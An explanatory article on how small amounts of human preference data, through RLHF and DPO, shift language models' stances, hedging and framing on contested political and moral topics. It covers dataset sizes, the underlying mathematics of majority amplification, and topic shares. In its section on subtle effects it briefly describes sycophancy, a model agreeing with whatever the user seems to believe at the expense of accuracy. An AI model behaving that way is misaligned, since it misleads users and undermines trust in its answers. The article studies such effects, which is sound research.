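# How small amounts of human preference data shape what language models say on contested political and moral topics

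## What preference data is and how little of it there is

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) that its developer has trained further to answer people's requests. The first and by far the largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model can continue a newspaper column arguing either side of the immigration debate, but it doesn't reliably answer a question about immigration, because much of the text it learned from doesn't consist of answers to questions.

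The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches that habit. People write example answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. In the stage after that, preference optimisation, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, an annotator says which is better, and further training makes answers of the better kind more likely. The records of these judgments are preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this sequence for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and most later recipes are based on it.

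Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on these methods, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of more written examples: judging is far easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good poem, or a fair summary of the abortion debate, can often still tell which of two is better. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result. They fall back on comparisons when no such check is available.

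### One comparison, from the click to the model

In an invented example, a user asks, "Should my country let in fewer immigrants?", and the model produces two answers. Answer A says that immigration helps the economy on balance, that fears about wages are mostly misplaced, and that the case for cutting numbers is weak. Answer B says that it depends on how much weight a person gives to wages, housing, cultural continuity and duties to refugees. It goes through the evidence on each and recommends nothing. An annotator reads both and clicks on B.

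Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used that mark only to discard the weakest preferences and gave equal weight to every comparison they kept.

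The dataset keeps only a preference pair: the prompt, answer B marked as chosen, and answer A marked as rejected. It doesn't include the annotator's reason. The annotator may have thought A was one-sided, disliked its conclusion because they want less immigration, or just found B easier to read, and the stored pair would be the same in each case.

There are two common ways to train a model on such pairs. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by training a reward model, which is a second language model altered to output a single number instead of text. The reward model receives the immigration prompt with each answer in turn, and training adjusts it until B scores higher than A, and likewise for the other pairs. A wider gap between two scores predicts a higher probability that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The next stage needs no further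 annotation. The chat model writes new answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to the reference model, which is the chat model as it was before this stage, partly because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, works on the chat model itself. For the immigration pair, it compares how probable the model now makes answer B with how probable the reference model made it, does the same for A, and adjusts the model so that B gains ground relative to A. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight. The model's own probabilities, set against those of the reference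 model, do the job of the reward score, and nobody has to generate and score new answers during training. (The formulas behind both methods matter for what follows from them, and the theory of small datasets takes them up.)

A single pair has almost no effect under either method. But if several thousand clicks lean towards answers like B, the trained model will tend to answer the immigration question with a survey of considerations. It may do the same for gun control, even if no annotator ever saw a prompt about guns. Whether and how far the habit spreads is an empirical question.

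### How much data this takes

InstructGPT is an old model now, but it is still the best-documented case from a leading laboratory. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues report about 13,000 training prompts with example answers and 33,000 with comparisons. There were more compared pairs than prompts, because a contractor ranked between four and nine answers for each prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairs. Another 31,000 prompts were used for reinforcement learning and needed no human judgment.

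InstructGPT also took little computation to train compared with GPT-3, the model it was built on. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one of these is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. OpenAI's labellers preferred this model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Part of this improvement came from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, before the comparisons were used.

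OpenAI used only 40 contractors and did not choose them at random. It screened for people who agreed with its researchers on how to rank answers and on which texts were sensitive, a category that included political material. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about a fifth were Filipino, about a fifth Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the contractors' preferences and to their own, since they had written the contractors' instructions, and they did not claim that either group was the right source.

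Anthropic's public dataset from the same year, HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless"), is of a similar order of magnitude. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on training methods, lists its four parts, totalling 160,800 training pairs. Bai and colleagues found that here too a few crowdworkers, roughly 20, accounted for about 80 per cent of the data.

Developers have published few figures since then. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) checked the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for the amount of human preference data used. Apart from InstructGPT and the Anthropic set, it found only one figure, about 1.4 million comparisons for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. OpenAI mentioned additional comparisons for GPT-4 but gave no number, and Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen reports gave none either. No leading laboratory appears to have published a total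 for a 2025 or 2026 model, and developers are generally disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' disclosures annually, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the areas where they were most opaque.

The remaining evidence is indirect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, puts a finished dataset for a reward model at 100,000 to 500,000 pairs and the price of one human comparison at $2 to $5. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, with much of the early material thrown away. At the handbook's prices, $500,000 buys 100,000 to 250,000 judgments, or a third as many pairs if three people judge each one. These rough figures from practitioners suggest, but don't establish, that human preference data still comes in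 hundreds of thousands of pairs, or perhaps a few million for a rich laboratory.

Preference datasets can also be large. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) were trained on 26 million pairs that people and AI systems curated together. Judgments by models are much cheaper than judgments by people, and Chalkidis describes a general shift towards using them. The claim that a small amount of human preference data has a large effect therefore rests on firm numbers for 2022 and 2023, but on inference for the models people use now.

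### Questions without a correct answer

A developer can make a preference pair for a mathematics problem without an annotator, by marking a correct solution as chosen over an incorrect one. If an annotator labels the pair instead and picks the wrong solution, checking will expose the error.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions of fact from questions of value with two examples about immigration. "What is the current immigration rate?" has a factual answer. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a judgment about what ought to happen, and two people who agree on every relevant fact can still answer it differently because they care about different things. When annotators disagree over a contested topic like this, using more careful annotators would not remove the disagreement, since the response each one prefers may reflect their values.

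Collection methods tend to hide disagreement among annotators. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time across all prompts, but most comparisons had only one judge, so the data could not show where they differed. The procedure in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has three people judge each pair and discards pairs with less than 70 per cent agreement. Two out of three is 67 per cent, so taken literally the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. That is a sensible way to weed out careless work, but on immigration it would discard the pairs on which people disagreed and keep those where one answer was plainly worse written or the annotators happened to share a view.

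### Overt and subtle effects

Preference data can have overt effects on a model's answers about contested topics. The model may start refusing to discuss abortion, for example, or it may take a side. These effects are fairly easy to count. Bhatia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label answers as support, neutral or oppose, and a manual check of 100 answers agreed with 92 per cent of its labels.

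Other changes leave the stance the same. Two answers to the immigration question might both decline to take sides, but one opens with pressure on housing and mentions refugees in its last line, while the other does the reverse. Both would count as neutral, yet they could leave a reader with different impressions. Besides this kind of framing, subtle effects include which considerations the answer mentions, its tone, how much it hedges, and how readily it agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment.

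The InstructGPT paper gives a non-political example of how instructions to labellers might shape a model's answers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size and density of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. The labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. They ran no experiment to test this, but it is plausible that a reasonable-sounding instruction could slightly bias labellers' choices, and that the bias could then affect answers to questions where nobody wanted it. On a contested topic, the same hedging could be mistaken for a deliberate policy of neutrality.

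### Example answers are different data

Much of what people say about the power of small datasets comes from supervised fine-tuning. In an early example, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned language models on a small set of texts written to express particular values and found that the models kept to those values better when answering questions. Such data shows the model what to write, while a preference pair only ranks two answers, usually ones that a model has already produced. If both answers take the same position on immigration, the pair carries hardly any information about which position to take.

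Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models through fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. Preference optimisation on standard public datasets then changed the models' stances comparatively little. They attribute this to the chosen and rejected answers in those datasets, which hardly differ in the values they express and so give the model little to learn from. When they built pairs that deliberately contrasted in stance, preference optimisation did shift the models' stances. An experiment in which a few hundred example answers shift a model's politics is therefore weak evidence that a few hundred ordinary preference pairs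 would do the same.

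## Why a few comparisons can change many answers

Preference optimisation rests on a short piece of mathematics, which already shows why comparisons can move a model a long way on some questions and hardly at all on others. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things that people have compared two at a time. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

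$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Conversely, if annotators pick A with probability $p$, the gap must be $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A developer trains a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

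On contested topics, the reward model represents a divided population as if it were one person with a mild preference. If annotators pick the answer that supports immigration 62 per cent of the time, 62 people in a hundred might always pick it and the other 38 never, or all hundred might lean slightly towards it and each pick it 62 per cent of the time. Both cases produce the same clicks and the same reward gap, so the reward model doesn't capture this important difference.

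### The penalty and its solution

The next step trains the chat model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the reference model. In symbols, training looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's probabilities. The first term is the average reward of the answers the model gives. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another: the average, over the model's own answers, of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving. With no penalty at all, as the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out, the optimum is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time.

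The best trade-off has an exact solution. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so $r(x,y)-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must come to the same number for every answer. Rearranging gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which derives the same result, describes this as tilting the original model by the reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions, and an answer that started at zero stays at zero.

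Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by solving this equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, this leaves

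$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO adjusts the chat model to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible under this expression, so in theory DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. Real training runs have finite data and stop early, so the optimum indicates the direction of change and its possible size but doesn't reliably predict the result of any particular run.

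### From 62 per cent to 98 per cent

In the immigration example, a 62 per cent preference gives the supportive answer a reward lead of $\ln(0.62/0.38)=0.49$. Suppose the reference model gives that answer 30 per cent of the time and all its other answers have equal rewards. The odds on the supportive answer start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With β at 0.5, training multiplies these odds by $e^{0.49/0.5}$, about 2.7, which raises the answer's probability to 53 per cent. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 134 and the probability rises to 98 per cent.

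| Probability in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 53% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 12% | 95% |

Developers mostly work towards the right of this table. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. They proved that the optimum raises each side's share of the annotators' choices to the power 1/β, which is between 10 and 100 for those values. By their calculation, if the reference model doesn't favour either side, an 80/20 split at β = 0.1 leads the model to give the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. A modest majority among a few dozen contractors could thus become nearly the only answer that millions of users see.

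This amplification is easy to justify when a question has a correct answer. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its replies. Slocum and colleagues add that disagreement among annotators is often noise. They cite a disagreement rate of 37 per cent in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, much of which is thought to be random, and favouring the majority filters out such errors. But on immigration, the 38 per cent prefer a different answer rather than choosing one by mistake, and the same amplification almost eliminates the answers they would choose.

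Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty, which both keeps the model near the reference model and preserves variety. A small β weakens both effects. Their alternative method weights the two effects separately. In theory, one setting of the variety weight makes the model's output proportional to the annotators' choices, adjusted for where the reference model started. When they trained models this way, answer quality declined before they reached that setting, and a middle value worked best.

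The reference model also affects the result. At β = 1, where there is no amplification, the supportive answer in the table ends at 41 per cent rather than the annotators' 62 because it started at 30. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which the reference model already gives one of two answers about 99 per cent of the time. RLHF can then discard the rarer answer almost regardless of what annotators think of it, as happened in experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

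Training can also lose more variety than the exact solution implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained eight toy models, which chose each symbol based only on the previous one, with a reward that marked each output as valid or invalid. With β at 0.02, over 99 per cent of their output was valid, but they had narrowed to a few outputs. They ended far from the target distribution, although models of the same kind could have come much closer.

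The bottom row of the table shows a stance that the reference model hardly ever takes. With the same annotator preference, an answer that starts at 0.1 per cent reaches only 12 per cent at β = 0.1. Halving β would raise it to 95 per cent in theory, but in practice the answer may rarely appear during training. If annotators compare two answers sampled from the model, an answer with a probability of 0.1 per cent appears in about one pair in 500, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes a related weakness in DPO, whose implicit reward is unreliable wherever the reference probability is very small. A developer who wants a rare stance would do better to write it into the candidate answers, or to start with example answers that express it.

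Under the formula, even a million comparisons would not change the stance if annotators chose the supportive answer half the time, because that answer's reward lead would be zero and the multiplier would be 1. This fits the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that ordinary preference pairs, which have little value gap, barely moved models' stances.

### How comparisons reach other prompts

For a few thousand comparisons to matter to users who ask about everything, their effect has to spread beyond the prompts that annotators saw. Under RLHF, much of this happens through the reward model. Developers often build it from the supervised fine-tuned chat model, so it starts with the distinctions that model has already learned, very likely including the one between a balanced survey and a polemic. The comparisons only have to teach it how to score those distinctions. The reward model can then score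 an answer about assisted dying even if no annotator saw a prompt on the subject, and it can score as many new answers as the developer generates. Any mistaken lesson from the comparisons spreads just as widely. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so its effects spread only through the weights that the chat model uses for all its answers.

Preference optimisation also has little to teach the model from scratch. Pretraining has already exposed it to columns for and against immigration, encyclopaedia entries that take no side, and forum posts that flatter whoever asked. Moving the supportive answer from 30 per cent to 98 per cent makes an existing behaviour more frequent without adding knowledge about immigration, so it should take far less data than teaching the model something new, such as the contents of a recent immigration law.

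General habits, such as hedging, agreeing with the user or refusing, probably spread furthest. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs on 200 contested topics, five pairs for each, and annotators choose the more hedged answer 55 per cent of the time. The five pairs on gun control are too few to reveal that preference. Over the whole dataset, the expected count is 550 out of 1,000, more than three standard deviations above an even split. Annotators' opinions on particular topics may point in different directions and partly cancel out, but a preference for hedged answers pushes the same way in every pair. The model can then hedge even on topics that have no pairs. Fine-tuning data on quite different subjects can also slant political answers.

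### Eighty answers at OpenAI

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early OpenAI experiment on how much a small dataset can change a model's answers. Solaiman and Dennison picked eight sensitive categories, including politics, terrorism and relationships, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. For politics, the model should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake, and should oppose interference with democratic processes. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words to 80 questions. Seventy questions covered broad subjects ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?") and ten targeted categories where the model had done badly.

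The 80 answers came to about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data. (OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gives the share as 0.000000211 per cent, but that is the fraction, and the correct percentage is 0.0000211.) Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on these answers. They also trained control models on passages from books and Wikipedia, to see whether good prose alone would have the same effect.

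Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, scored answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the stated positions. The average rose from 2.38 to 3.58 for political questions, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. The fine-tuned models did significantly better than the controls, and the gain was greatest in the largest models. One test question was how to "correct" electoral votes so that the right person wins. The original model advised doing this before the votes were certified to Congress, while the fine-tuned one replied that no such procedure existed. Solaiman and Dennison counted this as an improvement, although the new answer didn't explicitly oppose interfering with the count.

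The spread to new questions is the most relevant result here, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question among the 80. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed the desired attitude. They thought the method could bring out almost any position, but warned that it might struggle with cultures poorly represented in the pretraining text. The 0.1 per cent answer presents a similar difficulty.

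The political evidence is thin, however, because it comes from five test questions, with three answers to each from every model. The target was nonpartisanship, so the result doesn't show that 80 answers could make a model partisan. PALMS also used demonstrations rather than comparisons. Eighty comparisons between GPT-3's own answers would have provided no information about positions that GPT-3 never took.

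### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), mostly at Meta, generalised the idea behind such results in *LIMA*. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any preference data. Human raters judged its answers to be as good as or better than those GPT-4 gave in April 2023 in 43 per cent of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent.

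In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while adding more examples alone did little. A minor finding about refusals is the most relevant to contested topics. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed a refusal of all or part of an objectionable request, yet the model trained on the full set responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts. It handled only six of the ten malicious prompts safely, and tended to fail when the malicious intent was implicit.

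Later work supports part of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) groups the supporting evidence into three kinds: researchers have adapted pretrained models to difficult tasks with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a well-designed prompt alone. It also argues that nobody had properly defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format", which let supporters and critics talk past one another, and it offers a stricter definition based on information theory.

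The evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis comes mostly from tasks that require reasoning or knowledge. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a Llama model trained on 1,000 examples of mathematics or multi-step questions did far better on those tasks than the same model trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. So further training can do more than adjust style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of what aligned models had learned and add only that to the original models. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the resulting models still did worse than the aligned ones in mathematics and on a test of truthfulness.

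Whether a model hedges on abortion, which side it takes and how warmly it agrees with the user seem more like the safety results than the mathematics results, because a model doesn't need new reasoning skills to stop giving an opinion. The hypothesis could therefore be wrong about mathematics and still be roughly right about most of the behaviour that matters on contested topics, though neither paper tested political stances.

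### What changes inside the network

If preference training mainly selects among existing behaviours, we might expect it to alter the network only slightly. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the parameters of published models before and after this stage. Across several methods, including DPO, between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters were effectively unchanged. DPO left 81 per cent unchanged in one 8-billion-parameter model and 95 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. When the researchers repeated DPO training but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same model.

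Part of this effect comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of parameters receive a training signal at each step of reinforcement learning. Most of the resulting changes are lost because the compact number format that models compute with rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's size. They studied mathematics problems with automatic checking, not human preferences. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted with a method that allows for the number format, and found 36 to 92 per cent of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore still leaves more parameters unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, but these results don't support the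 claim that preference training changes only a tiny part of the network. Even in Mukherjee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter example, about 1.5 billion parameters changed, spread over nearly all the layers.

Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation for the sparse changes fits the selection account. Their experiments suggested that training on text close to what the model already writes is a main cause, while the KL penalty made little difference.

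Other researchers have studied the signals passing through the network instead of its parameters. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied internal signals from a tuned Llama model into its untuned counterpart, one layer at a time, and found that a few middle layers accounted for most of the shift towards preferred answers. The study was small, with one pair of 1-billion-parameter models and 80 preference pairs. The tuned model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the result can't be attributed to comparisons alone. This finding need not conflict with that of Mukherjee and colleagues, since small parameter changes in many places can add up to one simple change in the signals. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) makes a simple change to the signals directly, by extracting a direction from as few as a hundred preference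 pairs and adding it as the model runs. The method matched or beat DPO without altering any parameters.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence for selection in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*. They switched off parts of a network one at a time and measured whether each part helped or hindered the preferred answer. Often both kinds were active on the same prompt, so the network was already computing something that favoured the preferred answer, but other parts outweighed it. Intervening on a single part sometimes reversed the outcome. Small add-on controllers with 256 to 16,384 adjustable numbers, placed at the points that mattered most, gave results competitive with DPO, although the two methods were not matched on training data or computation.

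The tasks were answering from supplied evidence, writing film reviews with a given sentiment, and summarising, so applying these findings to politics is a guess. Zhang and colleagues also found that DPO weakened the opposing parts without reliably removing them. If stances on immigration work the same way, a model that gives the supportive answer 98 per cent of the time can still produce the opposing one, and a later round of training could bring it back with little data.

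## What topics preference datasets contain

A set of comparisons can shape a model's answers about abortion more or less strongly depending partly on how many of them concern abortion or similar topics. General-purpose datasets contain few such comparisons. When people choose their own topics, they mostly ask chat models about code, cooking and practical problems, and politics comes up in only a few percent of conversations.

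### Votes and conversation logs

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one, a tie or neither. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 of these votes, cast between April and July 2025, into 400 clusters by subject and grouped those into 53 categories. About 30 per cent of the prompts concerned programming and AI. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". More than 1,000 were only greetings, and voters picked a winner for 79 per cent of those.

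The category for history and geopolitics held 2,895 prompts, or 2.1 per cent. Three language models judged, by majority, that 1,158 of these (0.9 per cent of all the votes) raised a dispute on which reasonable people differ for cultural or political reasons. The largest group (444) asked for a political or historical evaluation, and 249 concerned Chinese politics or history. Only 88 asked outright for a value judgment, such as whether Israel or Palestine is in the right. Jung and colleagues looked for disputes only in this category, so they missed any under religion or philosophy, and the true share must be higher.

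Topic shares also depend on how finely researchers divide the prompts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) used 20 clusters and found that coding and software dominated, while *Chatbot Arena* (2024) used 600 and found that none held more than about 1 per cent of the prompts. Both can be true because many small programming clusters add up to one large category. Topics also vary with the tool people are using. In *Search Arena* (2025), a preference dataset for models that search the web, the biggest groups were technology comparisons (22 per cent), market analysis (12.3 per cent) and entertainment characters (10.6 per cent).

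Conversation logs record what people ask but not which answers they prefer. They are much larger than preference datasets, however, and give a broader count of topics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million public conversations. The study defined politics broadly, including elections, wars, courts and taxes, but also help with an official form or a complaint to a public agency. At least one political message appeared in 3.3 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a log of public ChatGPT services, 3.9 per cent in LMSYS-Chat, which comes partly from Chatbot Arena, and 18.7 per cent in ShareChat, which consists of conversations that users chose to publish.

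Nearly two thirds of the political messages asked for information, about a quarter asked for help with writing or documents, and 9.4 per cent expressed an opinion or argued a case. Users stated a position in 8.2 per cent of WildChat's political conversations, or 0.3 per cent of all its conversations. These shares of conversations understate how often contested questions come up, because a user can ask whether their country should admit fewer immigrants without stating a position, and the model may well take one in its reply.

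These percentages are rough. When people checked a sample of messages, they disagreed with 23 per cent of the "political" labels. Zu found a political share of 2.3 per cent for North American users of WildChat. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a different classifier and excluded casual mentions, found 3.5 per cent in 42,300 American conversations from the same source.

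### Subjects and values in Anthropic's dataset

Crowdworkers wrote the prompts in HH-RLHF specifically for the dataset. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found that the "helpful" part, about 73 per cent of the data, is mainly about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays. For the "harmless" part, workers tried to provoke bad replies. Their attempts fell into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, pranks, drugs and violence. None of the clusters is about politics, but some prompts are political. For example, one worker asked the model what it thought of Black Lives Matter. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the harmless part than in the helpful part. Comparisons that mention these groups may therefore teach a model how to deflect abuse more than how to discuss religion.

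In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) classified the same dataset by the human values it expresses. They developed seven categories from the philosophy and ethics literature, and five researchers labelled 6,501 texts by hand. In a trial on 200 texts, the researchers' agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Value category | Share of hand-labelled texts | Example from the dataset |
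|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | Where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | Which branch of the military is largest |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | Discouraging a user from robbing a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | Declining to compare Latinos to animals |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | Help with anxiety around other people |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | How to lose ten pounds quickly |
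| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | Questioning a user who wants to buy a slave |

The researchers then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on these labels and used it to label all 338,704 texts in the dataset (each preference pair supplies two). The classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time, and people who later checked 500 of its results found 84 per cent correct. It did best on justice and rights and worst on empathy and well-being. It assigned 1.76 per cent of the full dataset to justice and rights. The figure was 0.04 per cent in a set of comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web.

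The table's categories are values rather than topics, so the share of contested political prompts could be above or below the 3.12 per cent in the bottom row. A factual question about abortion law would probably count as wisdom and knowledge, like the question about the military. The published examples of justice and rights include a user who sees nothing wrong with hitting a dog.

The shares also show only how often each value comes up in the text, not which values annotators favoured. Obi and colleagues ran the classifier separately on the chosen and the rejected texts and got almost the same numbers: 33.84 and 33.71 per cent for wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76 per cent in both for justice and rights. Values could still have influenced the choices. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each, so in longer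 conversations it probably never reached the part that differed.

Including moral questions outside politics would raise the count of contested material, probably more in some datasets than in others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the kinds of claims users make differ across HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset for studying diverse values.

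### An estimate of the contested share

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured political slant in the training data of OLMo 3, whose developer releases the data for every stage. Of 223,736 English documents in the DPO data, 1.88 per cent leaned left and 0.42 per cent leaned right. The combined share, 2.3 per cent, is slightly below that of the supervised fine-tuning data (2.6 per cent) and less than half the average for the pretraining collections they examined (5.4 per cent). The share of documents about political subjects could be considerably larger, because an answer that sets out both sides of the abortion debate, for example, would count as neutral. The most common subjects among the slanted documents were ones that both left and right write about, such as the federal government, climate protection and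 relations with China.

Judging from these counts, perhaps 1 to 4 per cent of the comparisons in a general-purpose dataset concern politics. The lower figure comes from LMArena's disputed prompts and the upper from the conversation logs. That would be roughly 1,600 to 6,400 of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, and 330 to 1,320 of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons. Both estimates are extrapolated from other datasets, and the people who wrote prompts for Anthropic and OpenAI had different instructions from visitors to a website. The range also includes some uncontroversial political requests, such as summarising a tax form, and excludes moral questions that don't involve government, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

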